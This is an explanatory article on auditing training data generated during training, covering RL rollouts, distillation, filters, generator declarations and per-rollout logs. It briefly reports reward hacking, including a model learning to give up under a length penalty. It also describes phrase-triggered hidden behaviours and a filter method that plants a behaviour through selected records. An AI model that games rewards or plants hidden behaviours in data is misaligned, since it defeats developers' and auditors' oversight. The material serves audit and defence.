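# Auditing Training Data That Is Generated During Training

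## Training data made while the model trains

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by running examples, the training data, through the model and correcting it a little each time. The developer is the company that builds the model, and the auditor is an outside party who checks the developer's claims. An auditor who wants to know what the developer built the model to do will usually want to see the training data.

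For much of the field's history, developers gathered web pages, books and code, stored them as files, and trained models on them. Today, a program, a second model or the model being trained generates much of the data while training runs, and that data may be gone once it has been used. Auditing it means establishing from outside what it was and where it came from.

### Learning from a stored dataset

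Training normally starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large amount of general text. The company Reflection pretrained Beam, a model it released in October 2026, on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A pretrained model can continue almost any text but is not much use for a particular job, so developers fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller dataset chosen for that job. To make a mathematics tutor, a developer might collect records that each hold a question and a worked solution. The training program feeds in the question and adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives to each successive token of the solution. After enough records, the model writes solutions in the same manner.

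If the dataset is a file, an auditor has some good tools, including text search. A dataset for training a tutor, for example, should not contain shell commands or transcripts of a model operating a browser, and searching for them takes minutes. Search does miss things, though. Reflection's engineers searched their data for near-duplicates by measuring how much text two documents share, and they warn that this method can miss paraphrases, translations and short questions buried in long documents.

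The auditor can also read a random sample. If a fraction $f$ of the records is forbidden, a sample of $n$ records contains at least one forbidden record with probability $1-(1-f)^n$. When 1% of the records are forbidden, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing one. At one in 10,000, the same chance requires about 30,000 records, which is too many for a person to read, so the auditor needs a classifier.

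A hash is a short string that a fixed formula computes from a file, and changing even one comma in the file produces a completely different string. Reflection used a hash called MD5 to remove exact duplicates from 245 billion web pages, which left 97 billion. MD5 is fine for that, but people know how to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so an audit needs a stronger formula such as SHA-256. If a developer hands over a SHA-256 hash today and the file next year, the auditor can use the hash to confirm that nobody altered the file in between, but not that the developer trained on it.

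### Synthetic data and teacher models

Synthetic data is training data that software generates. The simplest kind doesn't require AI. For example, a short program can take a template for a maths problem about a train's speed, fill in the distance and time, and calculate the answer. It picks the numbers with a random-number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. The same program with the same seed will produce the same problems in the same order, so an auditor who has both can recreate a million problems without anyone having stored them.

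*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a real project that used seeds in much this way. It trained a model with the help of computers that volunteers contributed over the internet. To stop volunteers from picking easy questions, the system chose the questions using a seed computed from the machine's address, the training step and the number of batches that machine had already submitted. The organisers could recompute the seed and check whether the volunteer had used the right questions. This check covers only the choice of questions. The answers came from a language model and are much harder to recreate.

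Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, started with fine-tuning, continued with large-scale reinforcement learning, and ended with the distillation of smaller models. Auditing is easier when the teacher writes all its solutions before training and the developer saves them, because the auditor can inspect the saved file. But a teacher can also work during training. In one late stage of Beam's training, the student wrote 4,096 new attempts per step, and teacher models supplied their own probabilities for the tokens. The student learned from those probabilities, so that stage did not require a stored set of teacher-written answers.

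### One step of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training text. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for results. The model being trained is called the policy. The environment is the program that sets the policy a task, responds to its actions and scores the result, and a rollout is one complete attempt at a task. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage loop in which the policy produces rollouts, the system scores them, and the training algorithm uses the rollouts and their scores to update the weights.

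INTELLECT-2 is a convenient run to follow through one turn of that loop, since its developers published the details.

Each step began by drawing 256 prompts from the project's stored list of 285,000 tasks, 259,000 in mathematics and the rest in programming. The system added an instruction to each prompt to think for a certain number of tokens, picked from a short list of lengths. The prompts were therefore partly new, and searching the stored list would not have found the exact text that the policy received.

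The policy then generated 16 answers to each prompt, 4,096 in all. The answers differ because a language model draws each token at random according to its probability, rather than always choosing the most probable one. One different token early on can change the rest of the solution.

A program then scored the final answer, giving 1 if it matched the known answer (or, for code, passed tests) and 0 if it didn't. It subtracted 0.0003 for every token by which the answer missed the requested length, so a correct answer that ran 1,000 tokens over got 0.7. Scoring rules like this can easily teach the wrong behaviour. Reflection also penalised length, and its chief technology officer told Marshall that a model under a naive penalty learns not to solve the task, because giving up is shorter.

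Last came the weight update. What counts is how an answer did compared with the other answers to the same prompt. Fanucci and El Hassani (2026), in *Gumbel Substitution*, who also worked with groups of 16, give a common version of the formula:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. If we ignore length and 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training program raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, in proportion to these values. INTELLECT-2 did this in 8 updates of 512 answers each. The next step then began with a slightly different policy.

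If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore kept sampling until they had a full batch of groups whose rewards varied. A run can thus generate a lot of text that never affects the weights, so auditors should not treat a complete record of what the policy wrote as a record of what it learned from.

The same loop can be used outside mathematics. When the policy works at a command line instead of on an equation, a rollout becomes a long exchange in which the policy issues a command, reads the output, edits a file, runs the tests, and tries again. The scoring and the update can stay the same.

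### Why there may be no corpus afterwards

Beam was trained on both data prepared in advance and data generated during training. For pretraining, Reflection prepared the sequences in advance and stored them with notes on their provenance, and the training program could fetch any of them by number. In reinforcement learning, rollouts went to the trainer as the machines finished them. When the trainer failed, the job restarted from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the job's progress. The system could discard whatever it had generated since that checkpoint and generate replacements, which did not have to match the originals. Some of the text the policy generated therefore did not affect the final model, but a carelessly kept log would still list it.

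Training also replaces the model that wrote the text, because every update changes the policy. Beam's machines switched to new weights while still generating answers, so a single long rollout could come from several versions of the model. INTELLECT-2's relay servers, which passed new weights to the volunteers, kept only the last five versions. Unless someone saves the right checkpoint, nobody can give the same prompt to the same model again.

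Limited disk space is a weak reason for not keeping the text itself. Fanucci and El Hassani trained on 15.75 billion tokens of rollouts, which take up 63 gigabytes at four bytes per token, about what a cheap memory card holds. Reflection's system stored execution records, and INTELLECT-2 passed its rollouts around as ordinary data files. Developers can keep this material, but training doesn't require them to, and they may well delete it if they have no other reason to keep it.

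### How much of the work is generation

Reflection ran its main reinforcement-learning campaign for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GPUs, the processors used to train and run large models, and reports an output of over 100 million rollouts, or about 40 every second. That total includes preparatory runs and later work with teacher models. Elsewhere, the technical report gives more than 80 million for the twelve production jobs alone. An auditor would have to ask which of these a declared total covers.

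Most of the hardware in such a run generates rollouts and does not update weights. Fanucci and El Hassani put the share at 80 to 84% of the GPUs in recent large runs. They base this on Reflection's figures and on a Microsoft run. Reflection's figures, which also appear in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, are 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs on inference (running the model to produce text) for each GPU on training, or about 80 to 84% of the total. In the Microsoft run, 4,096 of 4,864 chips, or about 84%, did inference. Fanucci and El Hassani also cite INTELLECT-2, whose figure counts arithmetic operations instead of chips. Jaghouar and colleagues word that figure as a ratio of training to inference, but their text makes clear that inference was the larger part.

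| Run | What the figure counts | Generation to training | Share for generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, lowest ratio | GPUs | 3.9 : 1 | 80% |
| Beam, largest configuration | GPUs | 8,576 : 1,920 | 82% |
| Beam, highest ratio | GPUs | 5.4 : 1 | 84% |
| Microsoft run | chips | 4,096 : 768 | 84% |
| INTELLECT-2 | operations | 4.5 : 1 | 82% |

The agreement among three separate projects is striking, but three is a small number, and not every system has a fixed split to report. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system in which every GPU alternates between generating and training. The share also doesn't measure how much text a run produces. Through much of Beam's campaign, the inference GPUs took in more new tokens than they wrote, because an agent's growing conversation history goes back to the model at every turn.

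Even so, if Reflection had kept its largest configuration running for the full four weeks, generation would have used around 240,000 GPU-days. Pretraining used about 135,000, with 6,144 GPUs running for 21.9 days. At that rate, an auditor would need more computing to regenerate all the data than it took to pretrain the model.

### A mathematics tutor, or so the developer says

Suppose a law or treaty lets anyone train narrow tools but restricts the training of agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools and reacting to the results. An auditor then has to tell the two apart. Testing the finished model helps, but a developer can train a model to hide a skill until a particular phrase appears in the prompt, and no set of tests can try every phrase. The auditor therefore also needs the training data, which is separate evidence of what the developer trained the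 model to do.

The agentic part of a training run can be fairly modest. Fanucci and El Hassani trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 158 updates over 11 days. One eight-GPU machine computed the updates, and outside machines generated the rollouts. The model's score rose from 17.3% to 43.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, and from 28.4% to 74.8% on a set of command-line tasks. Part of that gain came from familiarity, since the training used tasks from the same families. Two of the run's seven environments were mathematics, and an auditor who saw only the rollouts from those two would have taken the run for a mathematics project.

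Suppose a developer declares that its model only answers school mathematics questions. The developer says it fine-tuned the model on worked solutions written by a teacher model, then used reinforcement learning on single-turn problems without tools. For each problem, the policy wrote one answer and a program compared it with an answer key.

The developer can easily produce the list of questions with their answer keys, and the auditor can search, sample and hash it, but it contains none of the text that the policy wrote and learned from. Beam's mathematics tasks had the same form, a question and a reference answer. The list would look the same if the developer had given the policy a command line and let it work on each question for forty turns, or had spent another month training the model to repair software without reporting it. In either case, the model might still be a good mathematics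 tutor.

So the auditor has three things to find out:

1. What was generated? This covers the teacher's solutions and the policy's rollouts as they actually read, including any tool calls, and which of them went into a weight update.
2. What produced it? The answer is the generator: the code, prompts, model weights, environments, seeds and whatever else determined the text.
3. Was anything else used? A full and honest record of the mathematics rollouts leaves this open, because a second training run on other data need not leave any trace in it.

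## The generator and everything it depends on

The developer of the mathematics tutor may no longer have the text its policy wrote. It can still have the generator, which is everything that together determined that text:

$$\text{data} = G(\text{code},\ \text{settings},\ \text{prompts},\ \text{weights},\ \text{environment},\ \text{filters},\ \text{seed})$$

$G$ is a function in the mathematical sense, so the same inputs always give the same data. If a developer runs it twice with the same listed inputs and gets different data, the list is missing an input. With language models, the missing input is often the order in which the GPU added floating-point numbers.

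Suppose the developer gives an auditor every input but one. Without the seed, the template program could have produced any of a huge number of problem sets. Without the prompts, the auditor doesn't know whether the developer asked the teacher for worked solutions or Python scripts. Without the weights, nobody can say which model answered. If the environment searched the live web, the same search will return different pages next month. Without the filter, the auditor might regenerate ten solutions to a problem and not know which three the student learned from.

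Some inputs are easy to overlook. *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* describes a small example from 2025 in which researchers generated training images of pedestrians. They gave three software components the same starting seed and meant it to increase with each image, but a bug kept the seed fixed in one component, an add-on that picked the prompts. The researchers could still reproduce the images because they had recorded every prompt. But an auditor who had only the seeds and a later version of the add-on, with the bug fixed, would have got different prompts.

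Reproducible Builds' *What's in a build environment?*, a guide to making the same source code compile to the same program everywhere, covers time zones, language settings and the order of input files. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, points out that when training runs on many machines, the random numbers it draws depend on how the machines share the work as well as on the seed. If eight machines draw from one random-number generator, the fastest gets the first number.

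Having the data doesn't establish what generated it, either. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (Chang and Zhu, 2026) describes two histories that leave identical records. In one, a source generated a training item. In the other, a different source generated the same item, and someone later attached the first source's label. No analysis of the stored record can distinguish the two. A large sample can still help narrow down what the generator was. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), a teacher with a secret prompt about a favourite animal wrote 10,000 number sequences. The paper's search method, which needed the teacher's weights, recovered a prompt naming the animal in 18 of 20 attempts.

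### Four kinds of generator

How much an auditor can regenerate depends mostly on who or what wrote the text.

| Kind of generator | What the auditor can regenerate | What the developer must store |
|---|---|---|
| A pure program | Everything | Code, libraries, settings, seed |
| A fixed teacher | The prompts, and the answers too if the auditor can run the same weights in the same way | The teacher's weights and seeds, or else the answers |
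| A teacher that scores the student's own text | The scores | The student's text and the teacher's weights |
| A policy in an environment | The choice of tasks, and the rewards if a program computed them | Complete rollouts, including the replies from tools |

A pure program, like the one that fills in train problems, is easy to audit. Many pipelines that rely on a language model also start with a pure program. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework of the same name that draws the topic, difficulty and similar attributes from probability distributions before any model generates text. An auditor can rerun that part even if they can't rerun the rest.

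Who holds a fixed teacher's weights matters a lot for reproducing its outputs. *Multi-Conditioned Diffusion Synthesis of Sand Boils for Low-Resource Earthen-Levee Inspection* (2026) describes generating pictures of leaks in flood banks with a model the researchers trained themselves. Every number they report follows from a saved model, a prompt record and a seed for each image, and each synthetic record comes with a small file listing its source image, prompt, seed and settings. If the teacher runs on another company's server, the developer can keep equally good records and still be unable to reproduce its outputs. Greco and colleagues warn that such services can change while the dataset's specification stays the same.

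In Beam's late training stage, for example, a teacher scores the student's own text. Regenerating that text would require a long series of checkpoints. Regenerating the scores is much easier, because the teacher can process a finished text in one pass and give a probability for every token in it. A developer that keeps the text and the teacher therefore doesn't need to keep the scores. The scores would also take up far more space than the text if the teacher gave probabilities for all of, say, 150,000 possible tokens at every position.

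A policy acting in an environment is the hardest kind of generator to reproduce. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2, has a training system that can switch to new weights in the middle of a rollout, as Beam's did. Storing such a rollout is much simpler than regenerating it, because to regenerate it an auditor would need every version of the policy that contributed, the exact token at which each one took over, and the same replies from the tools. A calculator will give the same reply again, but a live website may not.

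### Regenerable questions and archived answers

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) reports an experiment that falls partly on each side of this line. It produced test data, not training data, but had the same structure as a fixed teacher answering prompts from a program.

Six AI agents each handled one step of a simulated supply chain, and another model then tried to work out at which step a fault had come in. A program wrote 480 base cases, with the defect at each of five positions exactly 96 times. Each case ran in 12 versions, with and without the defect, five times over, through all six agents:

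$$480 \times 12 \times 2 \times 5 \times 6 = 345{,}600$$

That is the number of requests to each of two models. Anyone can rebuild these requests from the recorded seed, the released settings and the generator, whose hash Arslan stored. The raw responses came to 5.6 GB, and the only way to keep them was to archive them.

The agents ran on other companies' servers and sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the sampling is). Arslan's list of models includes gpt-4.1-mini without a date, so a reader cannot tell which version answered. For two other models, the list gives the temperature only as the provider's default, because the services did not let users set it.

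Arslan had reason to worry about this because two conditions that the study compared had run two days apart, and a change in the model on the server could have explained the difference between them. Arslan shuffled both conditions together and repeated them in a single session of 40,278 calls, and the effects were within 2.3 percentage points of the original ones. The finding held up, even though nobody could reproduce the text it was based on.

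The requests could be regenerated only because the software was designed never to pass one agent's answer to the next. Instead, it added the text of the defect and a fixed marker that the step was complete, so the program could work out every request in advance. In an agentic rollout, each request contains what the model wrote before, so if the third response is missing, the auditor can't rebuild the fourth request. The last stage of Arslan's study had the same problem because the investigating model read the agents' reports.

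### What a declaration should list

A declaration is the developer's statement of what its generator was. Software engineers have worked on a similar problem for years, because people download compiled programs they can't read and want to know whether they came from the published source code. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from a software security foundation, distinguishes this from a verified reproducible build, which an independent party has recreated. By that standard, a developer's claim that its training data is reproducible is unverified until someone else reruns the generator and gets the same data.

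Software also has a standard form for such declarations. SLSA, a security framework for software supply chains, defines a provenance manifest, a structured file that records how a program was made. One part defines the build, including its parameters and the files it depended on, and another describes the run. *package v1*, the documentation for a code library that handles these manifests, gives the example of a build script that downloads a second script, which in turn downloads an archive. The manifest should list both downloads. Likewise, if a generation script fetches its prompts from a server at start-up, its manifest should list those prompts.

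These standards assume more trust than an auditor should give. The Reproducible Builds definition lets the authors or distributors decide which parts of the environment are relevant. *package v1* requires only best efforts at a complete list of dependencies, and it treats verifying the internal parameters as unnecessary because users already trust the build system. In an audit, the developer owns the build system, so the auditor should decide what goes on the list and expect to check it.

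Chang and Zhu tried to trace the data in a pipeline that generates spoken Japanese for handovers between care workers. They could link all 113 recordings in one collection to their transcripts, notes and checklists, and follow a training file forward to two training runs that used the same 182 rows. But they couldn't determine exactly what had produced the recordings, because each gap in the records left several possible histories that fit equally well. The pipeline named its models by floating aliases, which can later point to different models. The recordings weren't labelled with the speech software or code version that produced them, and one checking prompt had no version number.

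Chang and Zhu's list of what to keep overlaps heavily with the ones from Hatta and from Greco and colleagues. For the mathematics tutor, a declaration along those lines would contain:

- **Code:** the exact version of the generation code, with a hash of every library and every file it downloads.
- **Settings:** the values in force during the run, after all defaults and overrides, including temperature, length limits, turn limits and tools.
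- **Prompts:** the full text of every template, including system prompts (standing instructions placed before the question) and the instructions for any model that judges answers.
- **Models:** a hash of the weights of each teacher, each judge and the starting policy. For a model on someone else's server, the developer can give only the provider, the dated version and the days of use.
- **Environments:** the version and hash of each environment, and every outside service it contacted.
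- **Filters:** each rule, threshold and judge, in order, with the number of samples that went in and came out.
- **Seeds:** the seed for each record or batch, and the rule that produced it.
- **Expected match:** whether a rerun should give identical data or only similar data. Hatta's term for the second case is a reproducibility budget, which states the permitted difference and the statistical test for it.

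The declaration should also mark what the developer doesn't know. SLSA's format treats a missing field and an empty field as equivalent, which would be a bad rule for the tutor's tools. An empty tool list means there were no tools, while a missing list could mean that the library's default applied or that nobody wrote the tools down. Chang and Zhu mark missing components explicitly for a similar reason.

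Most of this takes little work for the developer. NeMo Data Designer can publish a configuration file alongside the dataset, and another user can load it, inspect it and run it again. The models are again the weak point, because a NeMo pipeline refers to each one by an alias. The user can redirect that alias to a different server without changing any of the prompts, so an auditor who sees only the alias can't tell which weights produced the data.

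### Filters are part of the generator

Filtering helps determine what the student learns, because the student trains only on the samples that are kept, and many pipelines discard most of what they generate. Greco and colleagues describe one that generated 300,000 database queries and kept 96,500. Another started from 50,000 seeds to make examples of a model searching the web, and ended with about 7,000.

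If the generator produces sample $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and the filter keeps it with probability $a(x)$, then the student sees $x$ with probability

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,a(x)}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,a(y)}$$

Suppose that 1% of the teacher's candidate solutions contain shell commands, and that the filter keeps 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. Solutions with shell commands then make up $0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099)$, or about 8%, of the training data. An auditor who sampled the teacher's output before the filter would underestimate that share by a factor of about eight.

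Filters can skew a dataset without anyone intending it. Greco and colleagues note that they can remove difficult or rare cases and leave a balanced dataset unbalanced, and advise auditing the rejected records as well as the accepted ones. An auditor can't tell from a filter's rule alone how much it changed the dataset, because that also depends on the data it was applied to. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a filter that removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the output of a teacher biased towards unsafe actions, but at most 3 of 400 samples from the control teachers.

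A filter can also be used deliberately, to teach something that none of the surviving samples contain. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started with a preference dataset, in which each record has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. They gave a model a system prompt $s$ telling it to respond in Spanish, and measured how much this changed the probability of each existing response $r$ to its prompt $p$:

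$$\Delta(p, r) = \log \Pr[r \mid s, p] - \log \Pr[r \mid p]$$

Researchers subtracted the worse response's score from the better one's and kept the records with the largest differences. A student model trained on those records answered in Spanish, even though the original data contained no Spanish.

They explain that almost every record has a tiny correlation with Spanish, positive or negative. If each record randomly pushes the model by 0.01 in one direction or the other, the pushes from 10,000 records mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 1 either way. If someone keeps only the 5,000 positive records, the total is 50. The researchers expect the method to work less well on ordinary fine-tuning data, which is less varied, so it might work poorly with the tutor's worked solutions.

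An auditor could find the system prompt about Spanish by reading the filter, a program that was supposed to select good answers, but not by reading those surviving records, which are genuine entries from an ordinary dataset.

Filtering and generation can also be hard to separate. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, tested a pipeline that diagnoses why a sample failed and then has the model write a replacement to fix that fault, so the filter's verdict helps determine later text. They also found that a filter for made-up facts and a filter based on reward scores rejected largely different samples, so a declaration that mentions only "quality filtering" doesn't show what kinds of samples were removed.

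### Can an auditor read the code instead of the data?

The Spanish example suggests a shortcut. If the generator determines the data, an auditor might read a few thousand lines of code and skip the billions of tokens. For the parts of the generator that are ordinary programs, this works well. Suppose the program that writes the tutor's algebra problems contains these lines:

```python
problem = make_algebra_problem(rng)
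if rng.random() < 0.00001:
    problem = make_shell_task(rng)
```

The condition on the second line is true about once in 100,000 samples. An auditor who reads 10,000 random samples will miss the shell tasks with probability $(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000}$, or about 90%. An auditor who reads the code can easily see the branch that produces them.

How much this matters depends on what the auditor is looking for. In a run of 100 million samples, about the size of Beam's, the branch would execute around 1,000 times, which is probably too few to turn a tutor into a capable agent. A developer who wanted an agent would use far more agentic data, and an auditor would find it in a modest random sample. Rare branches are more worrying for behaviours that may take few examples to train, such as a hidden behaviour switched on by a phrase.

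The auditor also has to read the code that ran, including its libraries. That code shows only what the generator could produce. A branch might never run with the seed the developer used, so the auditor needs the data to see what the generator did produce. In the pedestrian project, the recorded prompts were more reliable than the settings, which would have led a reader to expect the prompt seed to change with every image.

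The shortcut fails where a model writes the content. The code for the tutor's worked solutions might be a short loop that sends each question to the teacher and saves the reply. An auditor can learn from this code which prompt the teacher received and how long the reply could be, but very little about what the teacher wrote. The weights and the other inputs determine the reply, but an auditor would have to run the model to see it, because nobody can work out the text by reading billions of numbers.

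Reading the data has its own limits. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that found 6,575 datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated area. On a selection of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers were right 63% of the time when picking which behaviour the data would cause. Guessing would have given 50%, and a frontier language model scored 86%. These cases were hard by design, and the readers had to predict an effect rather than spot something in the text. An auditor looking for agentic training has an easier job, because rollouts full of tool calls are easy to tell apart from algebra problems.

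The auditor needs to read both the generator's code and its output. When a program wrote the data, reading the code is quicker than reading the output and catches rarer cases. When a model wrote the data, the auditor has to read the output, but the code can still limit what could have happened. For example, if the software never connected the policy to a shell, the policy may have written shell commands in its answers, but it never received any results from them.

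### One turn or fifty

The tutor's developer said that its policy wrote one answer to each problem, without tools. In many training libraries, this is a matter of two settings. Prime Intellect's single-turn environment is its multi-turn environment with the turn limit set to 1, and the documentation for rLLM, another training library, defines single-turn environments in the same way. In Prime Intellect's tool environment, the tools are a list of ordinary Python functions. Reduced to the relevant lines, the declared pipeline would be:

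```python
max_turns = 1
tools = []
```

and an agentic version of it would be:

```python
max_turns = 50
tools = [run_shell, read_file, write_file]
```

The school mathematics questions, the answer key, the reward and the weight update can all stay the same. But the second version rewards whatever sequence of commands led to the right number, so it trains the policy to work with a computer.

Both settings matter:

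| | No tools | Shell and file tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit of 1 turn** | One written answer | The policy can call a tool but can't react to the result |
| **Limit of 50 turns** | A long exchange, if the environment has replies to give | Agentic training |

The bottom-left case needs a closer look because the replies could come from anything the developer has programmed, including a game or a simulated customer.

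An auditor could easily miss the change because the two lines often sit in a configuration file, or in the command that starts the run, rather than in the library's code. PSRL's *Agentic RL*, a guide to another training library, lists one setting that switches rollouts from single-turn to multi-turn and another that caps the number of turns. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* has an example that gives a small model a command line and up to 25 rounds of tool calls. It uses the library's general trainer for GRPO, a common training method that compares answers within a group. A hash of the training code would be the same for the tutor and the agent, so the declaration has to include the settings in force during the run.

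Checking one setting may not be enough either. verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* describes a setting that turns on multi-turn rollouts. Even when it is off, the library's tool-using loop can run if the developer has configured tools, because the dataset can send individual samples to it. The auditor would have to check the setting, the tool files and the dataset together.

Finding a shell environment in the developer's code doesn't prove that they trained on it. Prime Intellect uses the same environments for training, testing finished models and making synthetic data, so an honest developer might have one only to confirm that the tutor is bad at operating a computer.

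Even a declared limit of 50 turns is only a maximum. Prime Intellect's tool environment ends a rollout as soon as the policy replies without calling a tool, and on easy questions the policy may do that immediately. A run with a limit of 50 could average 1.1 turns, and the auditor would have to look at the rollouts to find out. A limit of 1 is stronger evidence, because if it applied for the whole run, the policy never had a chance to react to a tool result.

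## What a log of generated data must contain

Regenerating the data from a run like Beam's would take around 240,000 GPU-days and may be impossible if the policy used live tools. The alternative is to save the text when the generator first produces it. An auditor can then work out what happened from the stored records without running any model, which is called log replay. With a full log of the tutor's training, an auditor could count the turns in each rollout instead of inferring the number from a settings file.

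In one way, a log is weaker evidence than rerunning the declared generator. If a rerun gives the same text, the auditor knows that the generator can produce it, but a log is only the developer's account and could be false. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) describes a log for agents trained on two small control tasks, with a program that repeats every recorded action in the simulator and checks that the recorded result follows. Liu points out that a successful replay verifies the record but can't establish that the recorder was honest. It also can't recover the weights or random numbers behind the actions.

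Still, a false log has to be consistent, and the more fields it contains, the more a forger has to get right at once.

### One record for each rollout

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, recommends writing one line of JSON (a common text format for structured data) for every rollout. Verma's aim is to catch reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. An auditor needs most of the same fields and a few more. For one answer by the mathematics tutor, with invented values, the record might be:

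```json
{
  "run": "tutor-rl", "restart": 0, "rollout": 868452, "group": 54278,
  "task": "algebra-018834", "environment": "sha256:41d0...",
  "tokens": [8144, 279, 1217, "..."],
  "prompt_tokens": "1-96",
  "written_by": {"97-411": "checkpoint 211", "412-655": "checkpoint 212"},
  "probabilities": [0.83, 0.12, "..."],
  "seed": 5519027, "temperature": 1.0, "max_turns": 1,
  "tool_calls": [],
  "score": {"answer": 1, "length": -0.03, "total": 0.97, "scorer": "v3"},
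  "training": {"status": "used", "update": 213, "tokens": "97-655"}
}
```

| Field | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Run, restart, rollout and group numbers | Look for gaps and duplicates |
| Task and environment version | Compare them with the declaration |
| Prompt | Look for instructions that the declaration leaves out |
| Generated tokens | Read what the policy wrote |
| Checkpoint for each stretch of tokens | Load the right weights to test the text |
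| Seed and sampling settings | Try to regenerate the text |
| Probability of each token when the policy drew it | Test whether the declared checkpoint gives a similar figure |
| Tool calls and replies | See whether the policy acted and what it reacted to |
| Score, its parts and the scorer's version | Score the answer again and compare |
| Use in training | Separate what the model learned from and what it only wrote |

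The log needs a restart number because Beam's system could discard rollouts after a crash and generate different ones in their place. Without that number, two different texts could both be rollout 868,452. The system in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) gives each restart a new label so that late messages from the old run can't get mixed up with new work.

The log should contain the full prompt, exactly as the model received it. Verma's list has a hash of the prompt instead, which saves space and is fine for a developer who has the prompts elsewhere. But an auditor can't recover the prompt from a hash, and needs it to check whether the developer told the tutor that it has a shell.

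The log should also store tokens rather than plain text, because different token sequences can spell the same text. A model might write "12" as one token or as "1" followed by "2", and the two sequences have different probabilities. The training system in *Avalon-M1* collects the exact tokens on the server that runs the model. The software around the agents only exchanges ordinary messages with that server, so the developers didn't have to add token logging to each of their 147 environments.

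The server also keeps the probability the model gave each token when generating it. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains that a training system should save this number rather than recompute it later, because the training and generation programs can give slightly different probabilities even with the same weights. An auditor who recomputes the probabilities should therefore expect small differences. A large difference over many tokens would suggest that another model wrote the text.

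Verma's list includes only a digest of the tools' replies, to keep the log small. An audit needs the full replies, because the policy's next action depended on them. It also needs the failed calls. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) warns that a successful final transcript can hide failed tool calls and retries. If the tutor's log contained only the final solution, an auditor might not notice that the policy took forty command-line turns to reach it.

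A program computes the tutor's scores, so the auditor can run the declared scorer on the logged answers, and the results should match the logged scores. If the developer had secretly rewarded shell commands, the logged scores would be higher than the recomputed ones, unless the developer had falsified them too. Scoring code changes during a project, so Verma records its version with every rollout.

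### What DeepSeek records

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a log that already contains the most important field, the generated tokens. The scheduler on DeepSeek's cluster can interrupt any job to give its GPUs to a more urgent one, and hardware also fails. The system therefore keeps a write-ahead log for every request and appends each token as soon as the model generates it. After an ordinary interruption, the model resumes from the log and a saved copy of its intermediate results. If a hardware fault destroys that copy, the model can rebuild it by reprocessing the logged tokens.

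DeepSeek explains that throwing away unfinished answers and starting again, though simpler, favours short answers, because they are more likely to finish before an interruption. Suppose that half of a policy's answers are 1,000 tokens long and half are 10,000, and that each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being interrupted. About 90% of the short answers will finish, but only 37% of the long ones. If the system draws a new answer after every interruption, 71% of the finished answers will be short. A model trained on them learns to write shorter answers because the scheduler interrupted long ones more often.

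Restarting with the same seed would avoid this bias on a deterministic system where a request's output doesn't depend on the other requests processed with it. The second attempt would repeat the first token for token, so a long answer would stay long. DeepSeek accepts that this would be correct but rejects it as far less efficient, because the model would have to generate every lost token again, one at a time, whereas it can process logged tokens together.

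*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a later model, describes a system in which a long rollout can span several checkpoints, as in Beam's. Once enough finished samples have accumulated, the system stops all unfinished rollouts at whatever token they have reached, updates the weights, and continues the rollouts under the new checkpoint. A single checkpoint label for the whole rollout isn't enough, so the tutor's record above gives a checkpoint for each range of tokens.

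In the production runs that *T1* (2026) describes, no request spans two versions of the weights and every sample comes from the version just before the update, so one version label per sample is enough. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a system that tags each rollout with one version but installs new weights without waiting for pending requests to finish. A rollout in progress during an update may therefore contain text from two versions under one tag. The method in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) avoids this problem by recording the version for every token.

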